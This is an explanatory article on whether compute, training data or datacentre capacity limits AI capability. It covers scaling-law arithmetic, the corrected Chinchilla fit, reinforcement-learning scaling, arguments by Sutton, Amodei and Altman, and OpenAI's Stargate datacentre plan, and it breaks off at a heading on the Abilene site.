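# Compute, training data and datacentre investment as limits on AI capability

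## What compute, training data and datacentre capacity are

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training data is the text and other material from which a model learns. Datacentre capacity is the amount of AI computing that finished, powered buildings can run, and the industry usually measures it in gigawatts of electric power. Many people who build AI believe that only compute and data limit what AI can do. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in datacentres based on that belief; the Stargate plan of January 2025 alone came to $500 billion. Others think that good data, new ideas or willing customers are scarcer. Much of the argument is about quantities, so following it takes some practice in converting between dollars, gigawatts, chips and text.

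### From text to a working model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine its predictions, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The text goes in as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) splits the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens: four whole words, the full stop, and "Leiden" in two pieces. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. The training set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens.

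Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model predicts the next token throughout a passage, and the training program compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The correct answer is always the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. This stage uses enormous amounts of text and compute.

In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This requires problems, a reliable way to mark the answers, and a lot of compute, but little existing text, because the model's own attempts serve as the data. Chips also work less efficiently in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating attempts. When Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks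 AI, converts training runs into chip-hours, it assumes that chips deliver 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning.

Until about 2023, most of the growth in training compute was in pretraining, which OpenAI scaled up a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The balance has since shifted toward reinforcement learning. xAI ran this stage of Grok 4's training on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculation. It used ten times as much compute on the stage as it had for Grok 3, Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

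Inference means running a trained model to answer questions or do work. It needs no training data, but it uses compute for every token the model reads or writes. Its cost therefore grows with use, whereas the cost of a training run stops growing when the run ends.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The field's usual rule for sizing a training run also comes from Kaplan and colleagues. Each token that passes through the model involves each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Hence:

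training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Engineers approximate training compute as 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Text that the model goes through four times counts four times towards D. Inference doesn't adjust the parameters, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants a bigger model must train it on fewer tokens. The results of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. The earlier error came partly from using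 the same training schedule for every model, which made training on less data look worse than it was. By the new estimates, a model of 1 trillion parameters should be trained on 21.2 trillion tokens, and the best ratio at other sizes is also about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the finding at full scale. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as an older model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The result is convincing, though it compares only one pair of large runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as compute budgets grow because, in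 the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the models' error, extra parameters and extra tokens reduce error at nearly the same rate.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters (N) × tokens (D). At 20 tokens per parameter, 5×10^26 = 120 × N², so a run of this size would have about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, or some 30 trillion words.

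The real Grok 4 almost certainly looks different. One reason is the cost of use. A model of 2 trillion parameters needs 4×10^12 FLOP for every token it reads or writes, so by the time customers have put about 120 trillion tokens through it, serving them has taken as much calculation as training did. A developer who expects heavy use therefore does better to train a smaller model for longer than the 2022 ratio recommends. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives examples: Meta's Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters, saw 2 trillion tokens, and Google's Gemma 7B saw 6 trillion. That is about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter. (The paper prints these figures as multiples of the recommended ratio, which is a slip; they are 14 and 43 times it.)

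Developers now commonly train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures for 257 models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Very large models may be closer to 20. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which works out at 39 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, a higher ratio requires more data. With Grok 4's training compute, a ratio of 200 would mean training a model of about 650 billion parameters on about 130 trillion tokens, three times as many tokens as at a ratio of 20.

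The calculation also depends on the model's design. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N in the rule counts only these active parameters. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters in total. Outsiders cannot work out the number of training tokens without knowing how many of those parameters are active. Even that number would not be enough, because part of the compute went to reinforcement learning.

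The best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the 2022 study, cites later work in which a lower ratio was best for higher-quality text. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) compared several fits to one newer set of training runs and extrapolated them tenfold beyond the data, to 2×10^25 FLOP. At that budget, a formula of the 2022 type gave about 380 tokens per parameter, while the paper's own formula and two direct estimates gave 20 to 40. The ratio is therefore only a rough guide at budgets 25 times larger still.

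The 5×10^26 FLOP figure is also uncertain, though good enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100 chips (Nvidia's standard AI processor of the time) and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. It warns that the xAI statements behind these estimates are often vague. Dividing the FLOP by the hours implies that the chips ran at 57% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, far above the range that Epoch AI assumes elsewhere. Either xAI used the faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of the run or one of the estimates is wrong.

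### From money to a model

To get FLOP, a developer must either build a datacentre or rent from someone who already has. Building one means paying for land, buildings, a power supply, cooling and chips. The power supply limits the number of chips, and the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time gives the total FLOP, which are used with data to train a model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its datacentre estimates gives a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computing equipment, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on construction and land. Cooling and electrical losses add about a fifth to the power needed at sites owned by hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest datacentres, and more at other sites. A site that draws one gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes.

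Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. Amazon owns a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that the AI developer Anthropic uses. It runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, and the roughly 500,000 in its first seven buildings were equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Builders began clearing the land in February 2024, and those seven buildings were running by June 2025. Sixteen were running by late March 2026, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site at that date at 686,000 H100-equivalents and 910 megawatts of electrical power for computing. The table follows the chain from the first figure, rounded to 700,000.

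| Step | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $34.5 billion | $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power |
| Power for computing equipment | 910 megawatts | site estimate, March 2026 |
| Power for the whole site | 1.1 gigawatts | 910 megawatts × 1.2 |
| Chips | about 700,000 H100-equivalents | site estimate, rounded |
| Peak speed | 6.9×10^20 FLOP per second | 700,000 × 9.89×10^14, the 16-bit speed of an H100 |
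| Output of one run | 2.4×10^27 FLOP | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of peak |
| Efficient model | 4.5 trillion parameters, 89 trillion tokens | 6ND, with 20 tokens per parameter |

The run would use nearly five times as much compute as Grok 4's but only a little over twice as much text, because the number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant.

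Some of these inputs are generous. At the 15–35% of peak that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, the same 100 days give between 0.9×10^27 and 2.1×10^27 FLOP. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, however, roughly doubles the yield. The calculation also assumes that a single run uses the entire site for over three months, leaving no capacity there for experiments or customers. The starting figures are themselves estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI reckons that four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

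A run costs much less than building the site. A hundred days on 700,000 chips is 1.7 billion chip-hours. At about $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Epoch AI used for Grok 4, the run would cost about $3.4 billion, a tenth of the site's construction cost.

Money committed to a datacentre adds no capacity until the datacentre is working. In June 2026 two more buildings at New Carlisle had complete roofs but unfinished generators and cooling, so they added nothing to what the site could run. Epoch AI counts them as working from 19 October, which brings the site to 818,000 H100-equivalents.

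### What it means for a constraint to bind

Suppose a site has 150 megawatts of power and each chip, with its share of the other equipment, needs 1.5 kilowatts. That is enough power for 100,000 chips. If the owner has only 80,000, chips are the binding constraint, meaning that adding chips would increase the site's computing capacity but adding power would not. Once the owner has bought another 20,000, power becomes the binding constraint.

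Parameters and data limit a model less strictly than this, since adding more of either still helps somewhat. Huang and colleagues trained a very small model, with 27 million parameters, on 2.7 billion tokens and again on 10.9 billion. Four times the data lowered its error score from 2.74 to 2.65. A model with 85 million parameters reached 2.47 on 8.5 billion tokens, less data than the small model's second run used. At 10.9 billion tokens, the small model was limited far more by its size than by its data. In the formula that best fit their runs, whichever of size and data is scarcer accounts for most of the remaining error.

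Which input limits AI also depends on the result in question. People who call compute the limit may mean that it limits the ability of the best model, the amount of AI work that companies can serve, or the speed of AI research. A hypothetical developer might have sole use of the New Carlisle site as it was in March 2026, 41 trillion tokens of good text, and more customers than it can handle.

Text limits this developer's best model more than compute does, at least by the 2022 ratio. A 100-day run could make efficient use of 89 trillion tokens. To spend the whole compute budget on one pass through 41 trillion, the developer would have to build a model of nearly 10 trillion parameters, about five times as expensive to run as one of 2 trillion. It could instead train on the text twice or move compute into reinforcement learning. A second site of the same size would widen the gap between compute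 and text.

The amount of compute one developer can put into one run matters more here than the world's total stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so such companies could enlarge their runs by taking a bigger share. As their share rises, they have less room to expand this way, and their growth would depend more directly on how fast the whole industry can add compute.

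More chips, unlike more training text, would help customers who are waiting to use existing models. The 2.4×10^27 FLOP that would train one new model could instead process about 600 trillion tokens with an existing model of 2 trillion parameters, though somewhat fewer in practice because inference uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Compute alone is a poor measure of that supply because inference speed also depends on memory and the links between chips. By a measure that includes both, capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

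Research also uses compute, through many experiments that are small compared with a full training run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a typical programme. The researchers tested design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Training Grok 4, by comparison, took 246 million GPU-hours. The imagined developer could run thousands of such tests at once, and might well run out of people with something worth testing before it ran out of chips. But some of the choices that worked well in the short tests became unstable in longer ones. When only large experiments can settle a question, researchers compete for chips with customers and the next big training run, so compute can still limit research.

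## The case that compute and data set the limit

The idea that AI improves mainly through more compute and data is older than today's language models. Its best-known advocates are Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Their claims differ more than this summary suggests, and measurements support only some of them.

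### Sutton, Amodei and Altman

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that AI researchers have repeatedly made the same mistake by building human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning, which keep improving as compute grows. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more calculation beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with neural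 networks.

His explanation is that compute keeps getting cheaper while researchers plan as if the amount they have were fixed. The essay relies on four cases he chose himself and contains no measurements. It is almost entirely about compute and mentions data only in passing, and one of its examples, a Go program that plays against itself, generates its own training data.

Amodei set out his version in 2017 in a document with the title "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still holds it. Clever techniques, he said, matter very little, and only a few things matter much. He recalled seven, beginning with these:

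1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token, or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning

The other two concern normalisation and conditioning, numerical techniques that keep a large training run stable.

"Compute and data" is therefore shorthand for a longer list. Money buys the raw compute, the quantity of data and the training time fairly directly. The other items depend on people choosing the right data, keeping training numerically stable, and finding an objective that keeps improving the model as training scales up. Somebody had to discover that predicting the next token was such an objective. Under the hypothesis, some ideas do matter, but only a few.

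Altman's version, in *Three Observations* (2025), comes closest to an investment case. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. By that rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

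### The measurements from pretraining

Amodei co-wrote the first big test, a 2020 study in which Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over text it had not trained on. The error would be zero only if the text were perfectly predictable and the model predicted it perfectly.

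The error fell as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in an input cut it by the same percentage. With the best model size and enough data, the exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplied the error by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. When Kaplan and colleagues held model size constant and changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the error changed by only a few percent. This is good evidence for Amodei's remark about cleverness, though it covers variations on one design, the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

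Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending, but pointed out that it must flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues built the flattening into their formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the error, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the error added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the error added by finite training data.

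Their numbers for this formula turned out to be wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original team had averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of the team's lead authors confirmed. The original paper also rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone shifts the data term by about 13%. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

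| | Original fit, 2022 | Corrected fit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| Exponent a (parameters) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent b (tokens) | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best tokens per parameter for a budget like Chinchilla's | about 70 | about 20 |
| Fall in error above the floor from ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute multiple that halves the error above the floor | 88 | 49 |

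The last two rows follow from the exponents. When a developer splits extra compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the error above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), where C is compute. With the corrected values, the error shrinks as C^−0.178, so ten times the compute reduces it to 0.66 of its previous value. The correction helped the case for scaling laws overall, because Hoffmann and colleagues had also used two methods that don't depend on the formula, and both gave about 20 tokens per parameter while the faulty fit did not.

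For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives an error of 1.97, of which 0.157 is above the floor. That part falls to 0.104 with ten times the compute, 0.069 with a hundred times, and 0.046 with a thousand times, which is slightly more compute than Grok 4's training run used. The total error falls by less than 3% with the first tenfold increase and by less than 6% over all three.

Small differences in error can go with large differences in what a model can do, so this gain from a thousandfold increase may matter more than it sounds. The same formula gives Gopher, which was trained with about as much compute as Chinchilla, an error of 2.00, only 0.026 higher. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points more on the MMLU exam questions and 10.7 points more on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks. Some of that difference may come from other changes, since Hoffmann and colleagues also gave Chinchilla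 a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Still, a tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level would lower the error by twice the gap between the two models.

The floor is an extrapolated estimate rather than a measured end point. Its standard error in the corrected fit is 0.03, while the whole remaining gap at the scale of Grok 4 is 0.046. The data came from models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so the calculation also extrapolates a long way. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed slight curvature in their results at high budgets, which they left out of the formula. Refitting the formula is not routine either, because researchers still commonly start the search for the best values from a grid whose boundaries and spacing are purely heuristic, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that no accepted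 theory explains why this kind of error should follow a power law. The trend has held over an enormous range, which is strong empirical evidence for extrapolating it, but a theory would help researchers predict where it should stop.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Amodei says that Anthropic now sees the same scaling in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, with results on a wide variety of tasks rising linearly with the logarithm of training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) likewise describes a training method that sustains long, log-linear improvement, and Meta said that reinforcement learning for its Muse Spark model gave "smooth, predictable gains" (Fortune, 2026). These companies have an interest in saying so, but published experiments support these claims to a point.

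Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They measured the share of attempts that a model got right on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000.

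The middle of an S-curve looks much like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so the companies' reports and this curve can both be right about the same run. Their predictions differ at higher compute because only the S-curve has a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to results from a model with 14 billion parameters. Over the first 200 training steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When the researchers extended training to step 350, almost doubling the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but a run on mathematics and coding levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overpredicted its scores. If doubling the compute is enough to separate the two fits, a straight line through a company's past results is weak evidence about what ten times more compute would achieve.

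However, the ceiling can be raised. In an early version of the Khatri team's method, computing the last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02. Small numerical mismatches between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them had been lowering it. This result fits Amodei's full list, which includes two entries on numerical stability, better than it fits the shorthand. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, as did using a bigger model, which passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

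Pretraining therefore affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles. In the part of training they observed, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a fixed amount to the success rate. A model's error after pretraining predicted its later success rate, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. As the total compute budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed a similar pattern. Chess is a convenient test but also a favourable one, because a computer can check every move.

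These results have less predictive power than the pretraining laws. Khatri and colleagues used the early part of a run to predict how that same run would end, for one starting model and one set of problems. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted the best design for a model many times larger than most of those they had trained. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* makes a similar comparison and finds the reinforcement learning fits far less insightful.

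For inference, the best-known evidence is a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model in September 2024. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the compute it used to reason before answering. A cruder way to use more compute is to let a model attempt each problem many times. On BoxNet, a reasoning task, Cheng and colleagues' starting model solved 3.8% of problems at the first attempt and 34.0% within 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the figures were 9.9% and 51.0%. The starting model therefore solved about nine times as many problems with a thousand times the compute, but a user benefits only if they can tell which of the 1,024 answers is right.

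### From falling error to particular abilities

Developers cannot tell from a forecast of average error which tasks the next model will manage. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most MMLU subjects but did worse on college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. The average score was also hard to predict. In a forecasting competition, 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. Such surprises can favour people who bet on scale. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2023), described what scaling laws predict as "coarse-but-useful measures" of capability. He thought that was enough to attract investment, because a team could ask for millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the resulting model would be worth something.

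Reinforcement learning makes the gap between average performance and performance on particular tasks easier to see. Cheng and colleagues used it to train two models from different families, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Amodei argues that broader training fixes this. He recalls that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and did. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other kinds of task. He says that skills already carry over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. The experiment with Qwen and Gemma shows that this doesn't happen automatically, but it doesn't refute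 him, since 48,000 mathematics problems are the kind of narrow training data he means.

He has his own doubts about work that nobody can easily check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Even so, he puts the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. In 2019, when he first saw the scaling results, he would have said 50%. Both numbers are judgements about what a lower error and a higher success rate will lead to, and neither is derived from a scaling law.

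### The price of the next step

By the corrected formula, each halving of the error above the floor takes 49 times as much compute. The hundred-day run on the New Carlisle site would cost about $3.4 billion. At the same price for chip time, a run that halved its error above the floor would cost about $165 billion. Sutton's argument allows for waiting until compute gets cheaper. Altman gives the pace of Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, and at that pace a 49-fold improvement takes more than eight years. A company that wants the result sooner has to pay for more compute, which is why this view leads directly to datacentres.

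Altman's logarithm, if anything, overstates the returns to compute. It implies that each tenfold increase brings the same gain, but in the Chinchilla example successive tenfold increases lower the error by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023. The gains are equal only when measured as proportional cuts in the remaining error. That may be a sensible way to measure intelligence, but the experiments don't establish that it is.

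His first reply on cost is that prices fall, and he cites the price per token, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Moore's law would have roughly halved the price in that time, so most of the drop must have come from better methods, smaller models or pricing decisions. The drop is therefore weak support for the view that only compute and data matter.

His other reply is that value grows much faster than intelligence, so each step repays its rising cost. *Three Observations* offers no data for this. The closest evidence is perhaps Anthropic's revenue, which Amodei says grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. People clearly pay far more for AI than they did, but the totals don't show how much of the increase is due to better models, and how much to new products and to customers who just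 hadn't started using AI before. Amodei himself expects the growth to slow, and he has reasons for buying less compute than his own forecast might seem to justify.

### The method behind the curve

These laws describe what happens when a developer adds compute to a given method, but a better method improves results at every level of compute. Meta said that nine months of work on its models' architecture, training procedure and data selection let it match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Meta was comparing against its own model, so some of the gain may reflect how inefficient Maverick was. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that techniques hardly matter, as are measurements of algorithmic progress across the industry.

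Sutton can accept this more easily than Amodei can. His essay is about which methods work best, and he never denied that somebody has to invent them. Khatri and colleagues found an example of what he describes when some training recipes that looked better on small compute budgets fell behind on large ones. On this reading, a research team should judge an idea by how well it would work with far more compute than the team has now, and scaling laws help the team estimate that without using so much compute.

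Amodei could answer that his list of what matters already accounts for much of Meta's improvement, since it includes data quality and stable training. But a list broad enough to include data selection, training objectives and numerical engineering covers much of what AI researchers do, so few results could count against it. A fair test would be whether models lack some ability however far developers scale the known training objectives, and gain it only once someone finds a new objective.

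Sutton, who has since turned against language models as a route to human-like learning, thinks something of the kind is missing. Patel argued to Amodei that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that there is a real puzzle, because models train on trillions of words and people do not, but he guessed that it "probably doesn't matter". He said that models start as blank slates, whereas evolution has equipped the human brain in advance, so pretraining stands in for part of evolution as well as part of learning. Once trained, models adapt well to new material within a long prompt. Amodei's answer is plausible, but it is an analogy, and it makes the view that compute and data set the limit depend on developers continuing to find far more data than any person ever reads.

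## The case that datacentre capacity is the bottleneck, and the half-trillion-dollar plan

Many people who think compute limits AI also argue that datacentre construction limits compute. Chips are useless until they are installed in a building with power and cooling, and the first building at OpenAI's main site took 16 months from the clearing of the land. If developers can buy chips faster than anyone can finish such buildings, datacentre capacity determines how much compute is available, and so how fast AI improves.

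OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes this case, calling compute "the critical input that makes advanced AI possible". It describes a loop in which more compute makes better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more compute. It claims both that more capacity would let OpenAI serve more customers and that it would let OpenAI train better models, but the evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

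### What executives say they are short of

In February 2025 Altman wrote of OpenAI, "We've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs." Eight months later he appeared with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, on the BG2 podcast episode *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*. Nadella said his problem was instead power, and finishing buildings close to it quickly enough. He had enough chips but no "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to take them, and spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as quoted in TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*.

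Only Nadella's shortage is strictly a datacentre bottleneck, because he lacked places to put chips and more of them would not have helped him, whereas Altman was short of the chips themselves. Nadella's remark is also fairly credible, since it was an awkward admission from the head of a company spending so much on chips. Microsoft's later forecasts also suggest a shortage of datacentre capacity. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that in October 2026 the company cut its planned capital expenditure for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

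Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in February 2026 that the company's leaders worried most about capacity. He listed power, land and supply chains as constraints, a broader shortage than the one Nadella described. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, was less specific in October 2026. He predicted that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, partly because of the capacity Amazon adds each year. He evidently expects customers to take the new capacity as it opens, but he made this forecast while asking investors to accept very heavy spending.

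The best evidence of scarcity comes from prices. Oracle (2026), which rents computing to OpenAI and others, reported that demand for AI training and inference "continues to grow faster than supply". Its co-head Clay Magouyrk said on the earnings call that Oracle's GPUs were 97.9% utilised (Constellation Research, *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). When GPU contracts came up for renewal that quarter, Oracle renewed or resold the capacity at prices 20% higher. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old. Computer hardware normally loses value quickly as faster models appear, so rising prices for old chips are hard to explain without a shortage of working capacity. Oracle chose which figures to publish, but it would have struggled to charge more for old GPUs in a glutted market.

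### Stargate on paper

Stargate is the largest plan based on this view. Altman announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with President Trump and the heads of Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Altman called it the "most important project of this era" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*). The critic Gary Marcus called it the second-worst AI investment in history, after self-driving cars.

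OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in American AI infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility. The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investor from the United Arab Emirates. The technology partners were Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI.

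The January text has no figure in gigawatts. By July 2025 OpenAI was describing the same commitment as $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure", in a statement quoted by the American Public Power Association. By April 2026 it was describing a commitment to "securing" 10 gigawatts by 2029. This version is easier to meet, because a company can secure capacity by signing a contract, long before anyone has spent the money or finished a building.

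The new company also played a smaller part than the announcement suggested. In 2025 it had reportedly signed no contracts, and Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. In practice, Stargate became a name for separate deals between OpenAI and various builders, owners and lenders. In September 2025 the partners added five sites, chosen from over 300 proposals. That brought the plans to 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025).

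The table lists the seven American sites as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) described them in April 2026, with Abilene updated from Oracle's statements. The power figures cover whole sites, including cooling.

| Site | Planned power | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | first building due in late 2026, the rest by the end of 2028 |
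| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | foundations under way, due by the end of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | first building due in October 2026, the rest by the end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | foundations under way, due by the end of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | foundations under way, due by the end of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | some land cleared, no completion date |

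OpenAI has since added two larger sites. In July 2026 it reserved 3.2 gigawatts of power for a site in Georgia, according to 李's *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元*. In August it signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, with up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Both sites should start running in 2028, with construction continuing until 2032. Much of the capacity OpenAI now plans would therefore arrive after the four years of the original plan. OpenAI has also paused a project in Britain and dropped another in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

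### Abilene, the part that exists

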